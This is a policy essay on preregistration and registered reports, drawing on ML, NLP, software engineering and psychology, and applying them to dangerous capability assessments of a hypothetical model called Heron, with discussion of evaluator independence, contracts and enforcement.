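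The 2019 and 2021 workshops did lead to publications, although Søgaard and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had seemingly led to neither publications nor a change in practice. Their judgement about practice has proved more accurate. None of the largest general machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) appears to have added a registered-report track since, and the researchers who preregistered language-model studies in 2026 mostly did so on their own initiative.

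### Where registered reports took hold

Software engineering has gone further. The Mining Software Repositories conference (MSR) runs a registered-report track with the journal *Empirical Software Engineering*. Under MSR's *Call for Registered Reports* for 2027, four reviewers assess a plan of up to six pages. If they grant "in-principle acceptance", the authors carry out the study and send the full paper to the journal, which is likely to publish it if the authors followed the plan or thoroughly justified any changes. The paper must include a section listing every deviation.

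MSR has changed its policy on exploratory research. Its 2026 call allowed in-principle acceptance only for confirmatory studies. The organisers argued that reviewers couldn't promise in advance to publish, for example, a new deep learning method for predicting software defects, because nobody yet knew whether it beat a simpler method. For 2027, exploratory studies also qualify if the authors describe in depth how they will analyse and interpret the results. Elicitation is exploratory in much the same way, and the 2027 rule suggests that reviewers can approve such a search without knowing what it will find.

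The software maintenance conference ICSME kept the stricter rule in its 2026 track, according to its *Call for Registrations*. A third software engineering conference, ESEM, ran a track in 2023 (ESEM, *Call for Registrations*). Research on recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping or video sites, is closer to machine learning. ACM (2022) listed registered reports among the papers its new journal on the subject would accept.

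Peer review before the experiments takes time, as the organisers' schedules show:

| Venue | From proposal deadline to go-ahead | From go-ahead to deadline for results |
|---|---|---|
| ICCV workshop, 2019 | 21 days | 11 weeks |
| NeurIPS workshop, 2021 | 33 days | 28 weeks |
| ICSME 2026 | 39 days | 64 weeks |
| MSR 2027 | 76 days | 34 weeks |

Some researchers prefer a lighter alternative called results-blind review. Authors finish the study first and submit two versions of the paper, one without the results. Reviewers make a provisional decision on that version before seeing the results. Beel, Breuer and colleagues (2023), in *Results-blind Reviewing*, recommended piloting this for research on search engines and recommender systems. They worried that authors would keep submitting good results through the ordinary route and use the new one only for failed experiments, so they wanted the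 pilot to be a prestigious track at an established conference.

Results-blind review removes the reviewers' bias towards impressive scores, but the authors have already seen the results, so it can't stop them from running five analyses and submitting the best one. Reviewers also can't improve the experiment, although they can reject the paper for a poor design.

### The argument in language research

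Natural language processing (NLP) researchers have debated preregistration in more detail than most machine learning researchers. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned preregistration. They drew up questions for researchers to answer before different kinds of study. Before an experiment, researchers would state their hypotheses, data, data splits, settings and planned analysis. Before an error analysis, in which people read a model's output and sort its mistakes, they would also state which mistakes they expect, how they will choose the outputs, and how many judges will read them. This should discourage researchers from showing a few well-chosen successes next to a token failure.

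Søgaard and colleagues replied with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who supports preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart first worries that it would discourage exploration. He cites a study of BERT, an early language model, which found that what the model learned in one language carried over to others, especially between languages with similar structures. He doubts that the researchers could have known in advance which similarities would matter. Zeny answers that they could have registered the range of comparisons, or called the work exploratory and registered nothing. Socart then points out that if reviewers trust registered work more, supervisors will steer students towards safe hypotheses. Zeny says she would welcome that, which doesn't really answer his objection.

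A more practical problem is that most language research reuses public datasets, and a researcher who has read ten papers about a dataset already knows roughly what works on it. If registration had to come before data collection, each dataset would support only one preregistered study. Zeny thinks this rule would usefully push researchers to build new test sets. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest an easier approach, in which researchers explore existing data freely and then preregister a check on a new test set or a human evaluation of the model's output.

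Socart also argues that language experiments are quick and cheap to repeat, so other researchers soon correct a mistake. This argument was stronger when more models were small. Zeny replies that experiments are becoming more expensive, and van Miltenburg and colleagues add that a reviewer who spots a flaw beforehand can save researchers the cost of a useless study.

The two sides disagree about delay as well. Socart expects reviewers to lose time by reading every study twice. He also fears that a researcher could register an idea, discourage others from pursuing it and never do the work. Zeny says that a short plan takes less time to review than a full paper, and that the same reviewers will read the final version faster. Van Miltenburg and colleagues think registered reports would relieve the pressure to publish first, since authors with an accepted plan can take their time. They also note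 that researchers can keep a plan private, but Søgaard and colleagues point out that private plans can't prevent two groups from doing the same study.

Socart's point about negative results matters most for capability testing. A researcher can show that a technique helps with some task by finding one set-up in which it does, but would have to try every set-up to show that it never helps. Socart therefore suspects that reviewers are right to demand more from negative results. Zeny accepts that preregistration doesn't make a negative result easier to establish, and claims only that reviewers who haven't seen the outcome can't be biased against it.

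A claim that Heron can't break into company networks is also a negative result. Machine learning reformers want negative results to be easier to publish because journals neglect them. But a developer hoping to release a model may welcome a negative result, so a safety reviewer should be harder to satisfy. The reviewer could adopt a rule like that of the MSR conference, which welcomes negative results but expects authors to go beyond "we tried and failed" and offer some insight, such as why the method didn't work. Under a similar rule, Heron's evaluator would have had to explain where each failed attempt stopped, which would have revealed the attempts that ran out of tokens.

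Søgaard and colleagues conclude that preregistration should be limited to research where mistakes could do serious harm, such as legal or medical decision support. In those areas, reviewers could reject an unregistered confirmatory paper unless its authors relabelled it as exploratory. Dangerous capability assessments belong in this group. But Søgaard and colleagues are mainly concerned with false positives, and accept that stricter checks will cause researchers to miss some true effects. In a capability assessment, an unregistered finding of danger should still count, for the same reason that a deviation from the registered plan should weaken only a claim of safety.

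### A plan in two parts

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) presents a protocol for researchers who train models to predict outcomes. These researchers normally divide their data into three sets. They fit candidate models to the training set, compare them on the validation set, and measure the best model's accuracy once on the test set. The test set serves the same purpose as held-out tasks.

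A clean test set doesn't help if researchers choose the version of a question that makes their model look good. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model can be almost 100% accurate at predicting whether a post will get at least ten shares, while a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. Few posts reach ten shares, so even a program that always answered "no" would usually be right. Researchers who tried both versions might publish only the first.

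The protocol therefore has two registrations:

- Phase A comes before any training. Researchers state the question, the outcome, the information they will use to predict it, how they will build the training and test sets, how they will clean the data, how they will measure success, and which simpler methods they will compare against. They may look at the data beforehand to find missing values, for instance, but not at how the predictors relate to the outcome.
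- Phase B comes after training and validation but before the test. Researchers record the final method, its settings and random seeds, and the computing budget. They state whether they have ever seen the test data, list any secondary analyses and report changes to their phase A answers.

Researchers don't have to choose the type of model in phase A, because they can get a fair test score whichever they choose. In Carro and colleagues' PREP-Eval, by comparison, researchers register one main plan before collecting data.

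To see how people would use the protocol, Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students work in separate 90-minute video sessions. Each student had to predict depression in teenagers using a 2016 survey of American school pupils, with 12 possible outcome questions and 24 possible predictors. Before the session, the students received the training data with the outcome columns shuffled, so they could see how many people gave each answer but not which behaviours went with depression.

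All six trained a model, though one skipped validation. Several had trouble with phase A because they listed options they might try instead of committing to one. One student wanted to register two versions of the problem, one that sorted pupils into groups and one that predicted a score. Another registered a plan to fill gaps in the data with the average answer and decided during training that the most common answer would be better, but kept to the plan. Phase B was quicker for most.

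The researchers then asked what each student would do if the test score were lower than expected. Three said they would follow the plan. The other three described steps such as changing the settings and testing again, which would bias the score unless they reported doing so. All but one student saw some value in preregistration.

This observational study had no comparison group, so it shows that people can follow the protocol with some prompting, but not that the protocol makes their results more accurate. The split between the students also reflects only their stated plans, and it would be unwise to generalise from six people at one university. Still, three of them proposed reusing the test data shortly after researchers had explained why they shouldn't. Jessica Hullman, a co-author, acknowledged in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* that the protocol remains "an honor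 system" and warned against treating registration as a stamp of good science.

### What psychology's numbers can show

Psychology has much more experience with registered reports than machine learning. In the comparison that Chambers and Tzavella cite, 44% of registered reports confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary articles. Part of this gap may come from self-selection. Researchers who expect a clear positive result can publish it in an ordinary article, so registered reports offer more to those with risky ideas.

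A rough calculation shows how much of the 52-point gap the choice of safer ideas could explain. Suppose every study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. If half the hypotheses in registered reports are true, about 42.5% of the reports will be positive (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5%), close to the actual figure. Even if every hypothesis in ordinary articles is true, no more than 80% of those studies should be positive. Under these assumptions, safer ideas could explain up to 36 points of the gap. The other 16 points would have to come from something else, such as unpublished failures or analyses chosen after the fact.

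The split depends on the assumptions. If ordinary studies had a 96% chance of detecting true effects, safer ideas could explain the whole gap, but it seems unlikely that most psychology experiments are that sensitive. The format therefore probably changes what gets published, though this comparison can't measure by how much. A fairer test would randomly assign similar plans to the two formats.

Hofman and colleagues raise a related problem with preregistration in general. The researchers who choose it may already be the most careful, and those who need it most may avoid it. The same would be true of AI developers. If registered capability assessments reported danger more often than unregistered ones, the reason might be that registration prevented selective reporting. But it might also be that developers registered the assessments of their most capable models, or that the developers that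 registered employed better evaluators.

### From publishing a paper to releasing a model

With a registered report, a null result doesn't prevent publication. Heron's evaluator has different incentives, since it needs the developer's fee and would like to work with the developer again. The developer could offer a similar guarantee by agreeing to pay the same fee and allow publication whatever the score, but it can't promise to release Heron regardless, because the test is supposed to inform that decision.

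The schedules are a bigger obstacle. The quickest review in the table took three weeks, which is as long as Heron's evaluator had for the entire assessment, so reviewers would have to approve a standing protocol before Heron arrived and check only the additions during testing. Results-blind review could help with the additions. An evaluator could show a reviewer the final set-up and the logs of the practice runs, without the held-out scores, and ask whether the elicitation was good enough. A reviewer who doesn't know whether Heron passed can't let that influence the answer. If the reviewer finds the effort inadequate, the evaluator would have to continue, whereas a journal could reject the paper.

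The two-part plan would also work well for dangerous capability assessments. Before getting access to Heron, the evaluator would register the held-out networks, the scoring, the decision rule and the minimum elicitation effort. After the engineers freeze their set-up, the evaluator would register the exact prompts, scaffold and token limit, along with any changes to the first plan, and only then open the held-out networks. The second registration would record the final prompts, which a plan like AISI's leaves out, and would take little extra time because the engineers have to save the set-up anyway.

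However, the evaluator shouldn't copy the rule against trying again. A student who retunes a model after a disappointing test is likely to exaggerate how well the model predicts. Under the asymmetric rule for elicitation, Heron's evaluator could keep improving the scaffold after a failure, as long as it registered each new setup and tested it on fresh networks.

The NeurIPS workshop's standard for completed work, a good-faith attempt, would also be too lenient. That standard is reasonable for volunteers, and if seven of ten teams don't return with results, the field loses some papers. But an evaluator can make a good-faith attempt and still test Heron on only 20 of the 54 held-out networks before the launch. Even if Heron fails on all 20, its true success rate could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence, so the developer couldn't rule out the 10% rate in its decision rule.

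## Who has adopted preregistration and who could enforce it

A software engineering conference can require a registered plan because it decides which papers to accept. AI developers publish their own test results, so nobody else can make publication conditional on a plan. Even so, AISI preregisters internally, and Hong and colleagues publicly registered a dated plan for their laboratory trial with 153 novices. That trial was a dangerous capability assessment, but it studied models that were already commercially available, so no launch depended on the result.

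### An empty field in 635 records

In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues reported that the preregistration field on their Evaluation Cards platform was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

Some evaluators may still have tested a model under a registered plan. The platform mostly gathers published information, and it is designed to leave out pilot runs and commitments made before a test. Reuel and colleagues worried that asking evaluators for unpublished information would put them off, as it had with earlier reporting tools. The other field at 0.0% records whether a benchmark or model is still maintained, which developers have to volunteer. Many benchmarks clearly are still maintained, so an empty field is weak evidence about what people do.

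The field also describes a benchmark rather than a particular test of a model. If Heron's evaluator registered a plan to test Heron on a public question set, the question set's record might never include that plan. The platform gets its results mainly from a community repository, which is incomplete, and a private plan like AISI's would not appear there.

The gaps in what evaluators report after a test are more informative, because filling them would take little effort. None of the results for agent tasks included the limits on the run. Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to repeat the test, and the developers filled in none. A developer that doesn't report a token limit after a test seems unlikely to have registered one beforehand.

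### Twenty-nine case studies from Singapore

Öztürk, PRML's creator, read all 29 case studies that Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox had published from its 2025 and 2026 rounds, looking for decision rules. The sandbox asks participants in writing to publish their pass thresholds. Öztürk reports on his Manifund page that a reader could work out the decision rule in three of the 29, and that only one stated a numerical threshold. That threshold was 80%, a benchmark commonly used in US audits for hiring bias.

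Öztürk promotes a tool for registering such rules, so a poor result helps his case, although he also published his method and his judgement on each document. The sandbox tests applications built on AI models for problems such as made-up answers and leaks of private data. According to the AI Verify Foundation, testing takes up to three months and does not lead to regulatory approval. The figure of three in 29 is therefore not an estimate for dangerous capability assessments. Some testers may also have agreed on a rule with their clients but left it out of the case study, and a published rule may have been written after the test. Still, the review suggests that a written request has little effect if participants face no consequences for ignoring it.

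### What governments and experts have agreed

The government institutes that test AI models have agreed on a much weaker commitment than preregistration. Their international network consists of nine countries and the European Union. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members want evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test, and to refer to this in their reports. Heron's evaluator would have met that standard because it knew from the start that it was testing whether Heron could take control of a defended network, but that aim did not determine the token limit or the decision rule.

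The statement doesn't mention preregistration. Members had not settled how much evaluators should share about their methods, or how flexible a report template should be. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued guidance in July 2026 that covers existing automated tests but not red teaming or agent tests, which give evaluators the most freedom.

A separate project, Evals-Consensus, issued guidance in June 2026 after a public consultation and a Delphi survey, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes recommendations for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations, and a public statement of support signed by individuals and organisations. The digest's summary of the guidance does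 not mention preregistering tests, although the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) had called the project itself "functionally a pre-registered protocol". A Delphi survey can show which practices experts support, but it doesn't bind anyone to follow them.

Öztürk argues that the demand for preregistration now comes from several independent sources. He points out that NIST's January draft compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. He also cites PREP-Eval, Evaluation Cards and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper with 48 authors that recommends preregistering evaluation protocols. These sources are independent of Öztürk, but the three papers share authors. Anka Reuel co-wrote all three, and Patricia Paskov and José Hernández-Orallo each co-wrote two. The support may therefore come from a smaller circle of researchers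 than the number of documents suggests.

### PRML's search for a first customer

By late August 2026, PRML had a public registry and worked with several popular testing tools. AISI listed the PRML version for its own software in a catalogue of extensions. Nobody had yet paid for a pilot, but Öztürk was discussing two, priced between €3,000 and €7,500. Öztürk described adoption of this kind of verification as close to zero.

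He has said publicly that he will do no more than maintain the software unless, by February 1, 2027, someone refuses to accept an evaluation without a PRML receipt, a paid engagement closes, or another testing framework builds PRML in as an option. The page originally set a deadline of December 1, 2026 and counted only adoption by a testing framework. He disclosed both changes on August 29, saying that they were already in an internal record and the page was out of date. The new test is easier to pass, and outsiders can't check the internal record, but readers can see what changed because he listed the old criteria beside the new ones. A register of test plans should require everyone to do the same.

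One assurance firm told Öztürk that its managed assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing. He called this the best objection he had received and conceded that the need for another layer of verification might be narrower than he had thought.

The objection is strong when the client is the only reader. A bank that hires a firm to test its chatbot receives the plan, keeps a copy and can compare it with the report. But people outside the contract also need to be able to trust a dangerous capability assessment. Heron's developer and evaluator could both hold a good plan and agree to replace it after a bad result, and the regulator would see only the replacement. The firm could address this by sending the plan, or its hash, to someone independent before testing, which would take a few minutes and wouldn't necessarily require PRML.

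### Contracts and independence

Developers usually give evaluators access to non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, as Brundage and colleagues describe. The public rarely sees the terms, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. These contracts could require the evaluator to file its plan with a named custodian before testing, and allow the evaluator to publish any deviations from that plan without the developer's permission.

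If only one evaluator insists on these terms, it may lose work to others that don't. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They also suggest a body to inspect auditors, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Such a body could check whether an auditor had filed its plans on time without repeating any tests.

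Evaluators have begun to agree on common terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to use evaluators that keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks evaluators to be open about their methods, findings and access. But an evaluator could choose its methods after seeing the scores and still describe them openly, so to have the effect of preregistration, the letter would also need a condition on when methods are chosen.

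The forum has also issued AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's founding members include METR, RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. SecureBio follows AEF-1 and does not let developers redact its results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If it does redact something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. It also shares its held-out tasks with nobody, and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on its other tasks.

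Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 leaves large loopholes. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and its rules can't stop an evaluator from worrying about future access. In his invented example, a man leaves an AI company he founded with his sister and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

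A registered plan would limit how that evaluator could help his sister once testing began, because he could not raise the threshold after a high score without leaving a record. But he could still register a high threshold and a token limit that he expected the model to exhaust, so someone without the same conflict would need to review the plan. Preregistration also would not reveal the job offer, so an evaluator's contract needs to require both preregistration and disclosure of conflicts.

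### Journals, funders, insurers and buyers

Medical journals could enforce registration because drug companies wanted to publish in them. Journals have less power over AI developers, which can put their results in a system card instead, but they can still influence academic trials. Under *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a paper that documents its design and analysis but omits preregistration and disclosure fails one of the principles, even if its causal reasoning is sound. Reviewers can grade papers against the guidelines, and journals or funders could turn them into formal requirements. A funder could, for example, withhold its last payment until the researchers had filed their results and a list of deviations. That would help with unpublished studies, which journals have no control over.

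Insurers and government buyers have more influence over a developer's business. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include auditing requirements when they buy AI systems, with particularly strict ones for health and defence, and require developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. Neither recommendation is specifically about preregistration, but a defence ministry buying Heron could ask for proof that the evaluator had filed its decision rule before the test, and an insurer could charge more without that proof. The buyer would have to ask before the test, because the evaluator can't get a genuine receipt afterwards.

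Enforcement by buyers depends on their having something to lose from a misleadingly low score. An insurer might have to pay for a cyberattack, but a company that only wants Heron's advanced functions may prefer a seller that doesn't test thoroughly for dangerous capabilities.

### Laws, codes and the White House accord

Official rules could apply to developers that refuse voluntary terms, but a rule about testing or transparency doesn't necessarily require preregistration. The EU's code of practice, for example, sets a standard of 20 working days for the length of testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. A well-qualified evaluator given 20 days could still wait until the last day to choose the decision rule.

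California and New York both passed laws in 2025 that require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but as Heron's case shows, a framework can leave the test itself almost entirely unspecified. Under a White House accord of September 2026, AI companies have also promised to use outside auditors, though that promise does not by itself oblige anyone to file a test plan.

Auditors could ask for a registered plan. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own metrics and criteria instead of checking only those a company selects, and to adjust an audit's scope as problems emerge. Auditors could do both under a registered plan with dated amendments. A government that wanted to make preregistration compulsory would have to specify who files the plan, who holds it and what event sets the deadline. The deadline should be the first scored run, not the release, and the regulator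 would need the developer's access records to check that it was met.

### Costs and penalties

Registering is cheap. A hash costs almost nothing, and the more expensive of Öztürk's pilots would cost €7,500. Giving Heron one attempt at each of 54 networks, with 100 million tokens per attempt, would cost $10,800 at the invented price of $2 per million tokens, plus ten days' pay for two engineers. Most of the extra cost of preregistration would come from writing a precise plan, getting it reviewed and running every test it lists.

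Developers also risk commercial losses. A developer that registers may have to delay a launch if the evaluator can't finish the planned work in time, while a competitor that registers nothing can launch on schedule and never has to report a deviation. The medical journal editors reduced this problem by announcing one rule together, so that researchers couldn't easily avoid it by choosing another leading journal. A requirement for AI developers would similarly need to apply to all of them from the same date.

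If regulators rarely detect violations, a fine has to be large to change a developer's decision. Suppose restricting Heron's advanced functions would cost its developer $10 million in sales, and the regulator catches one in five developers that secretly change their decision rule. The fine would have to exceed $50 million ($10 million ÷ 0.2) for the expected penalty to outweigh the sales preserved. The FDA's record suggests that a regulator might not collect even a much smaller fine.

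An automatic consequence would be easier to apply. If the developer hasn't filed a plan before testing, a high score still counts, but the developer can't use a low score to justify lifting restrictions, and Heron's advanced functions stay limited to vetted customers. The regulator doesn't have to prove bad faith or calculate a fine, and the developer gains nothing by leaving the plan out.

This rule would catch a missing plan but not a weak or dishonest one. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present complete documentation as proof of a good evaluation, and developers could use a registration number the same way. A regulator would therefore have to read some plans closely and reserve its fines for false dates, hidden runs and concealed changes. It could choose these plans at random so that developers couldn't predict which ones it would read.
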